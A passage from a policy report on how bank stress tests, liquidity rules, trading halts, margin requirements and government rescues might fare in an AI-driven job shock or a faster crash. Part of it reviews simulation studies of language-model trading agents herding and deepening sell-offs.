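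The proposal specifies the speed as well. If unemployment starts at u, rises by r and peaks after T quarters, then after t quarters it is

u + r × (2t/T − t²/T²)

For the 2026 scenario, in which unemployment rises 5.5 points over seven quarters, this gives an increase of about 1.5 points in the first quarter and 0.1 in the last. The actual unemployment rate rose by more than ten points in April 2020. The fast case is much closer to the Fed's timetable than to the April 2020 jump, because displacement would take about seven quarters to climb from half its peak rate to the peak.

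The Fed has considered other designs. Its *Amendments to Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2019) mentions a floor of 11 percent instead of 10. In its 2025 proposal, the Fed discusses choosing a recession by its probability, such as the worst 1 percent of outcomes, but rejects the idea partly because the recession chosen would depend on the model.

The Fed could add an AI shock without changing its rule. It already allows itself to include what it calls salient risks, and earlier scenarios featured oil-price shocks and a hard landing for China's economy. But it faces little outside pressure to run a different kind of test. According to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026), none of the five comments on the draft 2026 scenario proposed a fundamentally different type of recession, and one called the draft overly severe and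 implausible.

A predictable test is also weaker because, as the 2025 proposal acknowledges, banks that know the scenario may rearrange their loans to lower their requirements without becoming much safer. In June 2020, former Fed governor Jeremy Stein complained that the test had become "something of a compliance exercise", according to Money and Banking's *Stress tests lack COVID-scale stress*.

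### The 2026 results

The recession in the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) begins when investors suddenly become unwilling to take risks. Share prices fall 58 percent in three quarters, and households and firms then cut their spending. Unemployment rises from 4.5 to 10 percent by the third quarter of 2027. House prices fall 30 percent and commercial property prices fall 39 percent.

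The Federal Reserve (2026) projected that the 32 banks in its test would lose nearly $708 billion. Yet their combined capital ratio would fall only from 12.8 to 11.2 percent and recover to 12.7 percent by early 2028, because they would keep earning interest and fees. The fall was smaller than in recent years, despite higher projected loan losses, because the banks had become more profitable and because interest rates fell less in the 2026 scenario than in the previous one, which raised their projected income.

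In February 2026 the Fed froze the buffers until 2027 while it reconsidered its models, so a bad result would not have raised any bank's requirement immediately.

### Beyond the design event in 2020

In early February 2020, the Fed published that year's stress test scenario, in which unemployment peaked at 10 percent. The scenario was out of date by mid-March. In April, Fed staff wrote three harsher ones and applied them to 33 banks with a combined starting capital ratio of 12.0 percent. The Federal Reserve's *Assessment of Bank Capital during the Recent Coronavirus Event* (2020) gives the results.

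| Scenario | Peak unemployment | Loan losses over nine quarters | Lowest capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from February | 10% | $430 billion | 9.9% |
| Quick recovery | 19.5% | $560 billion | 9.5% |
| Slow recovery | 15.6% | $700 billion | 8.1% |
| Second wave and second recession | 16% | $680 billion | 7.7% |

The quick recovery scenario had the highest peak unemployment of the three, at 19.5 percent, but did the least damage because unemployment started falling within months and many borrowers could catch up. In the other two scenarios, unemployment stayed high, and losses on credit cards, car loans and mortgages kept building. The length of a slump therefore matters at least as much to a bank as its depth, which is a concern if a shock displaces workers for years.

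The combined ratios also don't show how weak the weakest banks were. In the second-wave scenario, a quarter of the banks fell to 4.8 percent or lower, barely above the legal minimum. The Fed did not name them, but it stopped large banks from buying back their own shares and capped their dividends.

The real losses were far smaller. Banks wrote off about 0.5 percent of their loans in 2020, much the same as the year before, and about 0.25 percent in 2021, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Even in its quick-recovery scenario, the Fed had projected losses of 8.2 percent over nine quarters. Large banks finished 2020 with a higher capital ratio than they had at the start.

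Public money, which the Fed had deliberately left out of the three scenarios, explains much of the gap. The supplement raised unemployment benefits above many laid-off workers' old wages, and the Paycheck Protection Program lent small firms about $800 billion, most of which they never had to repay. Congress also let people with federally backed mortgages postpone their payments for up to a year, so borrowers who had lost their jobs did not have to default.

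But support doesn't explain the whole difference. The scenarios assumed that share prices would fall by half and house prices by a quarter, but both rose, partly because the Fed had cut interest rates. The analysis also used some deliberately cautious assumptions. The experience of 2020 shows that banks can come through unemployment of nearly 15 percent when the government replaces most of the lost income, but nobody has seen how they would do without that help.

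### When well-paid borrowers lose their jobs

A credit score measures how reliably someone has repaid debts and does not include their income or the risk that AI will take over their job. An accountant with a large mortgage and a perfect repayment record therefore looks like one of a bank's safest borrowers.

When national unemployment reached 10 percent in 2009, the rate among college graduates was about 5 percent. Banks therefore model borrowers' behavior on recessions that mostly spared well-paid office workers. If AI raised national unemployment to 10 percent mainly by displacing those workers, losses on their loans could be much higher than the models predict. But many of these workers would have savings, severance pay or a working spouse, and a homeowner whose house is worth more than the mortgage can sell it instead of defaulting.

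At the peak of the fast case, AI displaces 14.9 million workers a year. Suppose each owes banks $50,000, a fifth of them default, and the banks recover half of the defaulted debt. The banks would lose roughly $75 billion a year, or $170 billion over nine quarters. If the workers owed twice as much and two-fifths defaulted, the nine-quarter loss would be about $670 billion, nearly as much as the total losses in the 2026 test. The lower figure seems more realistic because government-backed agencies, not banks, bear the default risk on most American mortgages.

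Beyond these direct losses, lower spending would hurt shops and landlords that owe money to banks, and forced sales could push down local house prices. The 2025 proposal describes three regional slumps of this kind, in Texas in the 1980s and in New England and California in the early 1990s. Unemployment in New England rose from 3.0 percent in 1988 to 8.2 percent in 1992. Regional house prices fell only moderately, but steeply relative to incomes, and each slump set off a regional banking crisis. A bank that lends mainly around one technology hub could fail in an AI shock even if the national average looked comfortable.

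The large banks could take very roughly another $770 billion to $1 trillion of losses, on top of the $708 billion, before their combined capital ratio fell to the legal minimum of 4.5 percent. This estimate uses the 2020 analysis, in which each extra $115 billion to $150 billion of loan losses was associated with a fall of roughly one point in the ratio. The low point in the 2026 test was 11.2 percent, 6.7 points above the minimum. Many individual banks would be in trouble long before the combined ratio fell that far, and depositors would already be withdrawing their money.

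Banks can also survive a shock by cutting lending, which makes a recession worse. A bank with $8 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 8 percent. If it wants to get back to 10 percent and can't raise new capital, it has to shrink those assets to $80 billion, which means refusing loans to firms that might have used them to hire workers. British regulators set part of the capital requirement, currently 2 percent of risk-weighted assets, as a buffer they can release in a crisis so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The Fed has a similar buffer but has always set it at zero.

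### A slump longer than nine quarters

In the stress test, unemployment starts to fall after seven quarters and the banks' capital recovers. In the fast case, displacement would stay above half its peak rate for about 14 quarters. Some of the worst losses could come after the period the test covers, as they did in the 2020 second-wave scenario.

The slow case would last much longer but should be easier for banks. If displaced workers were out of a job for six months, unemployment would rise by only 1.3 points at its peak. A bank could cover the extra defaults from each year's profits, and it would have time to stop offering 30-year mortgages to people in shrinking occupations. Those people would then find it harder to borrow while they retrained.

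Interest rates may also differ from those in the 2026 scenario, where short-term rates fall almost to zero, helping many borrowers and raising the value of banks' bonds. If AI raised unemployment during a boom, as Cook described, inflation might keep the Fed from cutting rates, leaving borrowers without that relief. But share and property prices might not collapse in such a boom, and much of the $708 billion depends on their collapse. High unemployment would probably cost banks less than the Fed's scenario if asset prices stayed strong, but it could cost them more if interest rates were high and asset prices fell.

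The other two cases are more familiar. A sudden loss of millions of jobs would resemble 2020, and the result would again depend on how quickly jobs returned and how much aid the government paid. A hiring slump would barely affect banks at first, since young people without jobs have few mortgages and the federal government holds most student loans.

### Software companies and private credit

Banks could lose money on loans to companies that AI makes obsolete, as well as on loans to workers. Many software firms borrowed heavily when investors expected their customers to keep renewing subscriptions for years. If customers can use AI to write a substitute, some of those firms won't be able to repay. In the Citrini memo's scenario, these loans fail before mortgages do.

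Much of the money came from private credit, meaning funds that lend directly to companies and raise cash from pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals. Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS estimated in February 2026 that defaults in US private credit could reach 13 percent if AI rapidly disrupted borrowers. Banks are exposed because they lend to these funds. The rating agency Moody's put US banks' loans to private credit lenders at about $300 billion in 2025.

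However, the banks are well protected, because a fund's investors absorb losses before its lenders do. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of loans and has borrowed $50 million from a bank. If 13 percent of its loans default and it recovers half of the money, it loses $6.5 million. The investors bear all of that loss, and the bank loses nothing until the total passes $50 million. Private credit would have to do several times worse than the UBS estimate before the bank lost any money.

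The more likely problem is that funds and companies all want cash at once. Many of them have bank credit lines that they can draw on whenever they like. In March 2020 so many companies did this that the Fed assumed corporate lending had grown by 12 percent in one quarter. New loans increase a bank's risk-weighted assets, which lowers its capital ratio before anyone has defaulted. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) says that some private credit funds for retail investors were already limiting withdrawals.

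Banks and funds are also lending to companies that build data centers, which would suffer if AI fell short of expectations. That risk is nearly the opposite of the risk on software loans, so a lender with both kinds might be partly protected. But in a panic, investors could sell both before working out which ones AI had hurt.

### The Bank of England's plans for an AI shock

Britain's main stress test is milder on unemployment than the American one. In 2025 the Bank of England assumed unemployment would peak at 8.5 percent, which matches the peak after the financial crisis but is below the 11.9 percent reached in 1984. The scenario also included a 5 percent fall in output and a 28 percent fall in house prices, and the biggest lenders all passed, according to Newsio's *Bank of England warns of heightened risks but trims banks reserve requirements* (2025). On the same day the Bank lowered its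 benchmark for bank capital from 14 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets.

In March 2026, it seemed a test of mass job losses might follow. Bloomberg Law's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the Bank of England planned to war-game an AI shock and would consider adding the results to its stress tests to capture a surge in defaults by households and companies.

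Since then the Bank has moved slowly on job losses and faster on other dangers. Lyon (2026) reported in *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test* that a scenario the Bank released in June started with a fracturing of world trade. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) described AI turmoil as one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, which would cover investors and funds as well as banks. The Bank had not yet chosen a topic. The current exercise, on private markets, finishes in 2027, so results from an AI exercise would probably not arrive before 2028.

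In the current exercise's scenario, AI companies lose value and the technology's development stalls. This does little to test how lenders would fare if AI succeeded and their borrowers lost their jobs.

The firmest plan concerns cyberattacks. The Bank of England warns in the November edition of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that more capable AI agents have made cyberattacks and technical failures a bigger threat to the financial system. The Bank will therefore add advanced AI to its 2027 test of how firms cope with such disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 for the authorities to practice responding to several AI-related incidents at once. In a survey by the Bank and another regulator, 88 percent of responding financial firms expected AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high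 impact on their risks within two years.

These exercises cover fast failures that capital tests leave out, such as a payment system stopping within minutes. The results may be less useful than they should be, because firms take part voluntarily and findings come slowly. The 2026 round, which simulates the failure of a cloud provider, began in April, and its findings are due in summer 2027, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*.

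### Two days at Silicon Valley Bank

A bank can also fail before its loans go bad. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, had a capital ratio of about 12 percent at the end of 2022. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as the Fed raised interest rates. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling some of the bonds and needed new capital.

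Almost all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the $250,000 limit on federal insurance, and its customers knew one another. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the total. By the next morning they had asked for another $100 billion, and regulators closed the bank before it could pay. In 2008 Washington Mutual, a much larger bank, lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days.

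Rules on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay out cash when people ask for it, assume a slower run. Under the main one, the liquidity coverage ratio,

liquid assets ÷ expected net outflows over 30 days

must be at least 100 percent. Liquid assets are cash and things that are easy to sell, such as Treasury bonds. The rule sets an outflow for each type of deposit, from 3 percent for the most stable insured household accounts to 40 percent for many uninsured business accounts.

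Even 40 percent of all Silicon Valley Bank's deposits would have been about $67 billion over 30 days, or $2.2 billion a day. Customers withdrew 19 times that daily amount on the first day of the run. The rule did not apply to the bank because the Fed had exempted many banks of its size in 2019. The Fed later estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been 17 percent short of the required assets in February 2023. Meeting the requirement might have led the bank to hold safer assets and so avoid the panic, but the required assets could not have covered a run on that scale.

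The stress test would not have revealed the problem either. The bank had grown so quickly that its first test was not due until 2024, and the Fed's scenarios at the time assumed falling interest rates, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. In 2019 the Fed considered adding a shock to banks' short-term funding but postponed it, while admitting that the test did not address the risk of a run. The 2026 scenario specifies 28 variables, which do not include the share of depositors who withdraw their money.

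Supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Fed's own review, which Barr led, found that examiners had identified problems with how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but did not issue a formal finding about them until November 2022. In the summer of 2022, supervisors downgraded the bank's management and began drafting an agreement to make it fix its problems. They were still drafting it seven months later, when the bank failed within two days.

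### What has changed since 2023

Banks can now get cash faster. Silicon Valley Bank had arranged to borrow only about $5 billion from the Fed's standing loan facility and had not tested the arrangement in the year before it failed. In July 2023 regulators told banks to prepare for such borrowing and practice it, and over the following year banks pledged more than $1 trillion of additional assets as collateral. This is probably the most useful change, because a bank that can borrow against its bonds within hours does not have to sell them at a loss that its depositors can see.

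The rules have changed less. In early 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the agency that supervises national banks, suggested a liquidity requirement based on five days instead of 30, but regulators had not adopted one when he left in 2025. In the 2026 stress test, gains and losses on bonds that banks might sell still counted toward the capital of only certain large banks. Interest rates fell in that scenario, which raised the value of those bonds, so the test again could not reveal a problem like Silicon Valley Bank's.

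The Fed also has fewer people to spot the next one. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, announced a plan to cut the supervision division by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. She wants examiners to spend less time on procedures and more on serious financial risks. Silicon Valley Bank gives her argument some support, since it left its most dangerous problem unfixed despite 31 findings. But a smaller staff has to choose the right risks to examine, and in an AI shock many banks could need attention at once.

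AI might also speed up withdrawals. In 2023 people had to read a message, decide to withdraw their money and open a banking app. An AI agent managing a company's cash could withdraw all of it as soon as a worrying report appeared, at any hour, and thousands of companies using similar agents might withdraw at once. Bank of England officials already fear this sort of herding among AI agents that trade in financial markets. A run could then be over before supervisors saw the first figures, and the bank's survival would depend on what it had arranged beforehand.

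## Can market safeguards cope with faster crashes?

Depositors brought down Silicon Valley Bank in two days, but share prices can collapse within minutes. Markets therefore need some safeguards that start without a decision by officials. Exchanges use trading halts to pause buying and selling after a steep fall, and clearing houses collect collateral, called initial margin, in case a trader defaults. They base both safeguards on past price moves.

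### How exchanges arrived at 7, 13 and 20 percent

US exchanges stop all stock trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent they close for the day. After 3:25 p.m. only the 20 percent rule applies. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), also describes a price band for each share, set around its average price over the past five minutes. For large companies, the band usually extends 5 percent above and below that average. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

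Exchanges have repeatedly adjusted the rule that halts trading across the whole market to fit the last crash. They introduced it in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and set the first trigger at a fall of 250 points in the Dow, then about 12 percent. By October 1997 they had raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, but share prices had risen so much that these were falls of only 4.5 and 7 percent. Trading stopped that month on a day when many people thought it should have continued.

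The exchanges then switched to percentages, and until 2013 the triggers were declines of 10, 20 and 30 percent, according to the SEC. In May 2010 the Dow fell 9 percent, just short of the first trigger. The consensus afterward was that a halt would have been better, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), so the exchanges lowered the triggers.

### How a calm year produces a small margin

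Clearing houses collect two kinds of margin. Variation margin is the cash that traders pay, usually every day, to cover losses they have already made. Initial margin is a deposit against further losses, in case a trader defaults and the clearing house needs a day or more to close the position. International standards require it to cover at least 99 percent of the price moves that the clearing house estimates could happen in that time. The estimate depends heavily on the look-back window, which is the period of past prices used to make it.

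Suppose a clearing house sets margin to cover the price moves on 99 percent of the last 250 trading days. It can ignore the two largest moves, so it sets margin at the third largest. After a calm year, that move is 0.8 percent. A fund with $100 million of bond futures deposits $0.8 million and keeps another $4 million in reserve.

In the next five days, prices change by −2, +1.5, −3, +2.5 and −2.5 percent. The third-largest move in the window is now 2.5 percent, so the margin rate has more than tripled. The fund has lost about $3.6 million and has $1.2 million left. At the old rate, that would support a position of $150 million, so the fund could keep all its futures. At the new rate, it supports only $48 million, so the fund has to sell about half its futures while prices are falling. Other funds receive the same demand for more margin, and their sales may push prices down further and raise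 margins again.

European and British rules are meant to dampen this cycle. A clearing house can add a 25 percent buffer in calm times, give stressed periods at least a quarter of the weight when calculating margin, or keep margin above the level calculated from a ten-year window. In the example, the buffer would raise the calm-year margin from 0.8 percent to only 1 percent.

### The flash crashes of 2010 and 2015

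On May 6, 2010, the Dow fell 9 percent in about ten minutes, then quickly recovered, according to TD Ameritrade (2020). US regulators traced the crash partly to one investor's automated program, which sold $4.1 billion of stock futures without regard to price. At 2:45 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused futures trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and futures prices began to rise.

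Many individual stocks had no such pause. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000, and exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades. In 2012, the SEC approved the price bands for individual stocks to prevent trades at such extreme prices.

Those bands caused trouble of their own on August 24, 2015, when worries about China's economy sent the S&P 500 down about 5 percent soon after the opening. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of shares and should trade close to their value. But with some of those shares paused, dealers could not tell what the funds were worth, and many stopped offering to buy them. One large S&P 500 fund briefly fell 26 percent, about five times as much as the index. Exchanges have since changed how they reopen paused shares, but the problem is hard to remove entirely because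 traders in one market rely on prices from another, which they lose when that market halts.

### Four halts and a rush for cash in March 2020

The market-wide halts had their first real test in March 2020.

| Date | Trading stopped at | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

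On March 16 the index fell past the 7 percent threshold one second after the opening, before most of its shares had begun to trade. On three of the four days it closed below its level at the halt, so the halts slowed the falls but did not reverse them.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to calm the market without causing harm. But the group also found that stock futures could fall only 5 percent overnight before reaching their own limit, so they stopped providing useful prices well before the 7 percent drop that halts trading in shares. The futures exchange widened its limit to 7 percent that October. In *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, the World Federation of Exchanges reports that, on average, returns stabilized and selling pressure eased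 after trading resumed.

Exchanges and trading firms wrote the first report, and an exchange lobby published the second. Neither report could show what would have happened on the same days without halts. China had a much worse experience in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5 percent move and closure for the day after a 7 percent move. The two triggers were so close together that investors rushed to sell before the second. On January 7 the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators dropped the rule after four days of trading. The wider gaps between the American triggers make such a rush less likely.

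Initial margin protected clearing houses in March 2020 but drained cash from their customers. A review by the Basel Committee and other global standard-setters found that initial margin at clearing houses rose by about $300 billion that month. Variation margin peaked at $140 billion in a single day. Investors sold even US government bonds to raise cash, until the Federal Reserve stepped in to buy them.

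### When officials have to decide

Software can pause trading or demand more margin in seconds, but officials have to decide whether to cancel trades or buy bonds. In two British crises in 2022, markets moved a long way while officials were deciding.

On March 7, 2022, the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange jumped from about $29,000 to $48,000 a ton, as traders who had bet on a fall rushed to buy. Early the next morning it passed $100,000. The exchange had price bands that rejected extreme orders, but according to the financial regulator, junior staff on the overnight shift widened them and then switched them off. The regulator fined the exchange £9.2 million in 2025. Senior managers suspended trading at 8:15 a.m. and canceled the day's trades, worth about $12 billion. The exchange said that without these steps, its clearing house would have had to demand nearly $20 billion of margin,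 and several members would have defaulted. The market stayed shut for more than a week.

The second crisis began on Friday, September 23, 2022, when the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Investors sold its bonds, known as gilts, which lowered their prices and so raised their yields. Many pension funds had borrowed to hold more gilts than they could otherwise afford, because gilts rise in value when the cost of future pensions does.

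Suppose a fund has £100 of its own money, borrows £200 and buys £300 of long-dated gilts. These gilts lose about a fifth of their value for each percentage point that yields rise, so a rise of 1.3 points costs the fund £78 and leaves it with £22 of its own money against £200 of debt. Its lenders want more collateral long before yields rise that far, and if pension trustees can't send cash in time, the fund has to sell gilts.

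Before the crisis, these funds typically had enough collateral to absorb a rise in yields of 1 to 1.5 percentage points. The yield on 30-year gilts then rose by about 1.3 points in less than a week. Its four-day rise was more than twice as large as any other since 2000. On September 28, 2022, the Bank of England announced that it would buy gilts, and the yield fell by about a point that day. The Bank bought £19.3 billion over the next two and a half weeks, which gave the pension funds time to raise money. In 2023 it recommended that these funds be able to withstand a rise of at least 2.5 points, almost twice the move in the crisis.

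The speed of gilt sales did more damage than their size. According to the Bank of England, after war broke out in the Middle East in early 2026, hedge funds sold about twice as many gilts as pension funds and insurers had sold in the 2022 crisis before the Bank stepped in. But the hedge funds sold over a month rather than a week, and the market kept working. Larger buffers helped, although the shock was also milder. Non-bank investors faced margin calls of only about £0.4 billion on interest-rate contracts in the first days of the conflict, compared with about £13 billion in 2022.

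### Software shares in early 2026

News about AI has already moved markets. On February 3, 2026, investors sold shares in software and data companies after Anthropic released tools that let its AI assistant do legal and other office work. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell about 16 percent in a day, and Bloomberg put the affected companies' total loss at about $285 billion. The Citrini memo set off more selling later that month.

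The stock market's safeguards were not under strain on February 3. The S&P 500 fell less than 1 percent, far too little to trigger a trading halt, because investors were selling the companies they thought AI would hurt rather than selling everything.

Funds that lend to software companies had more trouble. Worries about AI's effect on borrowers were one reason some private credit funds had to limit withdrawals. The cap, typically 5 percent of the fund each quarter, works like a trading halt. The Bank of England judged that these limits had largely worked as expected, but warned that they can encourage people to ask for their money early. If investors request 10 percent of a fund, each gets only half of what they asked for, so a nervous investor has a reason to request money before others do.

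A broader fall in AI shares would force some investors to sell. The Bank estimated in July that leveraged exchange-traded funds in the United States, which borrow or use derivatives to magnify daily returns, held about $200 billion. A fund that aims for double the market's daily return has to sell after every fall to keep its exposure at twice its assets. If all of these funds had that aim, a 7 percent drop would force them to sell about $28 billion by the close of trading. Hedge funds' borrowing to buy shares had also grown by about 40 percent in a year.

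### How AI could change a crash

Most trading firms do not yet let AI trade by itself. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said that firms mainly use autonomous AI for research and other low-risk tasks, but that this could change quickly. Some small investors have gone further. The brokerage Robinhood reported about 150,000 accounts with AI agents by September 2026.

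Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, economists who study financial crises, argue that AI could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. In a panic, an investor who expects others to sell does best by selling first. AI systems can gather evidence and act on it much faster than a committee, and each can anticipate that the others will do the same. But if they conclude that the shock will soon pass, they may buy instead, and prices may recover before a panic starts.

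In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund reported signs that markets are reacting faster to news. When the Federal Reserve publishes its long meeting minutes, share prices now tend to move in the same direction in the first 15 seconds as they do over the first 15 minutes. The initial move was a less reliable guide to the later one before language models appeared in 2017. Faster reactions make prices more accurate as long as the software interprets the news correctly.

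Trading mistakes become dangerous when many traders make the same one. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across large economies, listed similar trading by firms that share models and data among AI's main risks. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven language models responded to 64 trading scenarios, after removing the part of each response that the gap between price and true value could explain. The remaining parts were more alike between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so buying from several suppliers may offer little protection. However, the 21 pairs of models compared all come from the same seven models, so they provide weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would.

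If each trader's leftover behavior has variance σ² (the square of its standard deviation), and ρ is the average correlation between traders, then the variance of the average across N traders is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010. The variance would be 0.0021 with ten independent traders, but it is about 0.011 with ten of these models and still 0.010 with a million.

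In a simulated market, this similarity helped when the models received accurate information, and prices stayed closer to true value as AI traders replaced random ones. Then the researchers gave every model the same misleading commentary, claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only AI traders, pricing errors rose to five to seven times those in a market of random traders. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily they follow instructions.

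### A crash that the price bands miss

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested whether the trading pause for single shares would stop AI agents from causing a crash. They recorded how three language models traded after price changes and bad news, then put hundreds of agents that behaved the same way into a simulated market for one share. Each agent made a decision every four minutes. After one unconfirmed report that the company was under investigation, most agents sold everything they held. With 400 agents and no pause, the price fell by almost 10 percent. They then added the pause and ran the test 300 times with 200 or 400 agents, but the pause never started.

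These agents were too slow to trigger the band, which was built for sudden drops and moves with the price. Suppose a share trades at $100 and then falls steadily to $92 over four minutes. Its average over the past five minutes is $96.80, so the lower edge of the band is 5 percent below that, at $91.96, and trading continues. If the share had dropped to $92 in a second, it would have hit the edge at $95. A market-wide halt does not have this weakness, because it compares prices with the previous day's close.

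The agents also worsened a crash that other sellers had started. These results come from the model most inclined to sell as prices fell.

| Simulated market | Average deepest fall |
|---|---|
| No AI agents | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, deciding every four minutes | 17.3% |
| The same, with the single-share pause | 12.9% |
| 400 agents, deciding every minute | 35.9% |
| 400 agents, from three different models | 12.8% |

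One of the three models never sold in response to price changes alone, and with its agents trading, the fall was 9.2 percent. Mixing models therefore helped in this case, but it did not prevent the crash after the bad news, when all three tended to sell.

Some safeguards made matters worse. When the researchers gave each agent a stop-loss, an order to sell automatically after a 3 percent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each round of sales pushed more agents past their limit. A rule that made agents stop trading after the same loss prevented them from deepening the fall. A spiral similar to the one caused by stop-losses occurred on October 10, 2025, in cryptocurrency markets, which have no market-wide halts. Exchanges automatically closed about $19 billion of positions that traders had bought with borrowed money, as each wave of forced sales triggered the next.

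The simulation exaggerates the danger for large companies. Selling just $12 million of stock over ten minutes lowered the simulated price by 2.6 percent, as it might for a rarely traded stock. Every agent owned the same stock, and most sold their whole holding in one order. When agents decided at different intervals, from one to ten minutes, the share of runs in which the market crashed after the bad news fell from 100 percent to 13 percent with 400 agents, but was still 97 percent with 600.

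### Could AI steady prices instead?

AI traders might also be less prone to panic than people. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a classic experiment in which each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. Language models relied mostly on their own clues and copied earlier traders less than human participants had. The models could still be led to herd when herding was the rational choice.

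The design may have made the models look steadier than they are. Each of the 32 artificial traders gave the average answer of four language models (Lee, 2026), and averaging removes some of the odd decisions that a single model would make. A market can also still crash when traders follow the crowd less. In Wang and Saxena's market, the agents never copied one another, but they sold together because they read the same news in the same way.

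The risk of runs also depends on the kind of AI. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with simpler programs that learn by trial and error. The simpler programs coordinated well but were prone to extreme runs. Language models produced runs less often, but their behavior varied and was hard to predict. A Bank of England paper, summarized in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*, raised the possibility that AI could also make investors less alike by giving each a strategy suited to their circumstances.

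Nobody has settled the question in a real market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of the research, found evidence on both sides and no study that applied the usual measures of herding to live AI trading. The Bank of England told Parliament in April that it would test whether AI agents amplify sell-offs (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). In June it joined *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), in which central banks will watch language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. Breeden said such work could show whether markets need a kill switch that stops faulty AI systems from trading.

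Stock markets are probably the best prepared for a faster crash, because trading halts market-wide within moments of a 7 percent fall, whoever is selling. But investors still owe their debts during a halt. Someone who owes margin but can't sell shares has to sell something else, often government bonds. Government bonds mostly trade directly between dealers and investors, so no exchange can stop the whole market.

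Hedge funds have borrowed heavily to hold the same government bonds in several countries. Some cut their positions in the fall of 2026 and helped push up French yields, although the Bank of England found little effect on other markets. When pension funds were selling gilts in 2022, the Bank had three working days to decide how to respond. If AI systems managed the hedge funds and sold as much in one afternoon as the pension funds did that week, officials would have to agree on a rescue before the market closed.

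## Can governments add missing capacity during a crisis?

Governments and central banks have often expanded their response after a shock arrived. In September 2022, the Bank of England had set nothing aside for pension funds, but it decided within days to buy gilts, which ended the funds' crisis. If governments and central banks can always expand their response this way, a half-empty benefit fund or an overly mild stress test matters much less.

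### Two votes on a bank rescue

On September 20, 2008, five days after Lehman Brothers failed, the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets from banks. The House rejected the plan on September 29 by 228 votes to 205. More than two-thirds of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats opposed it, according to PBS News Hour's *House Rejects $700 Billion Bailout; Stocks Plummet* (2008). The rescue was unpopular, and MPR News' *House rejects bailout plan* (2008) noted that elections were five weeks away.

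ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008) reports that the S&P 500 fell 8.8 percent that day in response. On October 1 the Senate passed its own version by 74 to 25, adding tax breaks to win votes, according to McEowen's *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008*. The House accepted it two days later by 263 to 171, and President Bush signed it the same afternoon.

The law let the Treasury change its plan. By mid-October the Treasury had decided to invest $250 billion directly in banks, which raised their capital much faster than buying mortgages would have. The government made a profit when the banks repaid the money, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) later estimated the whole program's net cost at about $31 billion.

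### Two weeks in March 2020

The pandemic response was larger. President Trump declared a national emergency on March 13, 2020, and signed the CARES Act on March 27. The act provided about $2.2 trillion, a tenth of a year's GDP, for payments to households, loans to small firms, aid to states and the three temporary unemployment programs. The Senate had passed it 96 to 0 on the night of March 25, hours before the Labor Department published the first record claims figure. Senators could act without that figure because they could see that restaurants and schools had closed.

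The $600 weekly supplement cost $275 billion in fiscal 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. All unemployment benefits had cost $27 billion the year before. No state would have saved for a tenfold increase, but states didn't need to because the federal government paid for the supplement.

The Federal Reserve did not need a new law for much of its response. It cut interest rates and announced on March 15 that it would buy at least $700 billion of government and mortgage bonds. Eight days later it removed any limit on these purchases. Its assets grew from $4.2 trillion in early March to about $7.2 trillion in early June. It also used an emergency power, which requires the Treasury secretary's approval, to lend well beyond the banking system.

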